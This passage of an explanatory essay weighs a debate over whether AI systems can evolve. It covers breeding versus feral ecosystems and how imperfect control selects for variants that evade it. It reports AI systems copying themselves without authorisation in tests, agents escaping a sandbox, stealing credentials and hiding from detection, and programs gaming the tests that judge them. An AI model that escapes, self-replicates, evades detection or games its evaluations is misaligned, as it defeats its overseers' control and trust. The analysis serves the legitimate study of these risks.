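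The two sides also disagree about whether many people acting separately count as breeders. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can copy and modify the models. Müller and colleagues think the resulting mix of users, hobbyists and competitors is more like an ecosystem than a breeding program. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers, each with their own preferences, bred medieval crop varieties. He compares anyone who selects chatbots to keep users hooked with tobacco companies, whose products do harm because of human intentions.

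This defence works for deliberate choices, but Boudry himself says that many of the farmers' decisions were unconscious. Suppose users prefer whichever chatbot flatters them a little more, and companies keep the versions that users prefer. Flattery could then increase without anyone aiming for it, so people can control which systems reproduce without directing the outcome.

### What the test can't see

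Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who wrote *Evolvable AI*, answered Boudry's letter in July 2026. Their *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour alone, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Simple arithmetic supports the point about tests. A model that fails badly once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If people then used it a million times a day, it would fail badly about a hundred times daily.

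In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is a risk but says the same was true of all breeding until recently, since breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. The comparison leaves out that an evolving population can adapt to the test itself, as Avida's programs did when they evolved to stop copying themselves during Ofria's test. But those programs were already competing to copy themselves, so the case is better evidence about a partly controlled ecosystem than about ordinary AI development.

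The same disagreement extends to deception. Müller and colleagues say deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry answers that moths with more convincing false eyes on their wings leave more young, whereas a language model's future copies don't depend on how well it deceives anyone. He thinks a model that produces deceptive text is continuing the kind of story it learned from people. He may well be right about a single conversation, but his argument is less convincing about development as a whole, because developers keep the models that score well, and GenProg's empty list scored well without doing the job.

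Neither side has measured how close an ecosystem scenario is. The reply appeals to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm, and to the "converging 'intuition'" of its authors and Hendrycks. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from burning fossil fuels. But he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he finds it plausible that some AI systems will go feral one day, by accident or through malice. The two sides still disagree about how soon this might happen and how bad it would be.

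### Control that selects for escape

Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to stop a self-copying system will favour the variants that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose each program turns into 50 copies a day and defenders delete 99% of them. On average, half a copy survives, so the population halves daily. But if one program in a million is slightly harder to find, and defenders delete only 97% of its copies, an average of one and a half survive and its descendants increase by half each day.

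| Day | Ordinary programs | Harder-to-find programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 8 |
| 10 | 977 | 58 |
| 13 | 122 | 195 |
| 20 | 1 | 3,325 |

For two weeks the defenders would seem to be winning. The figures are averages, and a lineage that starts from one program could easily die out by chance.

The example also gives a reason to think that control doesn't have to be perfect. If no such variant existed at the start, the ordinary programs would make about 100 million copies before dying out. If one copy in a billion had the right mutation, there would be only about a 10% chance that one ever appeared, and the defenders would probably delete it. People eradicated smallpox with imperfect control. The defenders' odds would be much worse against a system that could look for ways to hide, so it matters a lot whether variation is blind.

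Defenders can improve too. Boudry compares feral AI to computer viruses, some of which alter their own code. Antivirus companies have fought them for decades without final victory or catastrophe. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. These are reasons to expect a long struggle rather than a sudden defeat, though it could still do great damage.

### Today's systems, one condition at a time

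Much of this dispute is about the future, so it helps to check which conditions for evolution AI systems already meet. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators look for five properties: copying, lasting inheritance, variation, selection, and access to tools and computers. The aim is to assess whether a system can "become a lineage" as well as how capable it is.

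An AI model is a file, and a company can run thousands of identical copies of it. Usually a person or a company's software starts each copy, though agents can start other agents where their developers allow it. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but they agree that this ability did not come from evolution.

AI systems also have heritable variation, although exact copying doesn't produce it. Developers train a model further or merge it with another, and later copies inherit the changes. People make most of these changes, but AI systems now make some themselves. Rana and Singh describe an agent that revises its own instructions, skills and memory as it runs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine edited the code of its own descendants. Computer viruses, by contrast, copy themselves without permission, but Boudry and Friederich note that most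 of them have no source of variation.

AI systems also differ in how much they spread. Companies withdraw weak models, and customers choose among the rest. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program made the selection using tests that people had picked. People therefore still do most of the selecting, though nobody deliberately controls it in every case.

Today's AI therefore meets the minimal definition of Darwinian evolution in the breeder scenario. For an ecosystem, the same systems would have to make lasting copies of themselves without permission, the copies would have to inherit differences, and those differences would have to affect how many further copies they made. The systems would also have to run on somebody's computers for many generations, and the owners could switch those computers off if they noticed.

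A reader of Boudry's second essay objected that the distinction between domesticated and feral AI had already broken down in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to this reader, the agents stole login credentials, set up many short-lived environments to avoid detection, and carried on over a weekend without human help. The break-in is strong evidence that developers don't fully control what their agents do. But to found a lineage, the escaped agents would also have to leave descendants that differed from one another and competed to spread.

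### Software that evolves with its users

The computer scientist Edward Lee doubts that people direct even ordinary software as much as they think. In *Is Software the Result of Top-Down Intelligent Design or Evolution?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, he argues that software evolves together with human culture. Programmers introduce mutations and recombine programs by building new ones from existing modules. Successful software earns money, which pays for more software, and people come to depend on it much as they depend on their gut bacteria.

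Lee borrows an example about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copied existing boats, but badly made ones sank after a voyage or two and nobody copied them, so in a sense the sea shaped the boats. Lee suggests that teenagers may have shaped Snapchat in the same way. He calls this process facilitated evolution because he still thinks programmers' decisions strongly influence the result. His argument weakens the sceptic's claim that people design every new kind of machine, since people can design all the parts of something that nobody planned as a whole. It doesn't support the idea that software can evolve without people, because people still do the copying.

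Machines can now also produce the new ideas that people select and pass on. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports an experiment in which players learned from earlier players, some of them machines. The machines found a better strategy that people almost never discovered on their own. Human players chose whom to learn from and preferred the machines. In populations that began with some machine players, everyone in the last generation had learned from a machine, either directly or through earlier players.

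### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that growing dependence could eventually make humans and AI a single individual on which selection acts. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labor in which humans provide energy and reproduction and AI handles information. It lists as early signs AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

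Depending on AI doesn't by itself make people and AI a new evolving unit. People also depend on electricity, but a person and a power station don't reproduce together. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey accepts that current language models persist and improve without reproducing. They can change the conditions under which people evolve, but no human–AI pair yet leaves descendants that resemble it.

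Rainey describes two ways this could change. AI systems could become self-copying lineages and then form partnerships with people, as microbes once did with each other. Or AI could remain a human product and become part of human inheritance, for example if every child received an assistant derived from those of its parents. Families with different assistants might then have different numbers of children, and selection could act on the family and its assistants together. He thinks people could easily miss such a change because AI would have started out as a tool.

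Evolution through AI assistants passed from parents to children would be very slow, because a child takes about twenty years to grow up. Developers replace their models within months, so an inherited assistant might keep little from the parents' version except its stored data. Selection would have nothing stable to act on unless that data made a lasting difference.

Businesses could change faster. They already vary and compete, but Rainey says they don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like the first. Competition would then favour the combinations of business and AI that produced the most successful descendants, and employees might keep their jobs only if they followed the system's routines.

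Rainey warns that people would not be guaranteed the leading role just because they created AI. When two microbes merged to form the cell with a nucleus, one became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Hochberg is less worried because many transitions in which the parts lost autonomy also produced more stable forms of life. Both reason from a few ancient cases, all involving living things that could already reproduce before they joined.
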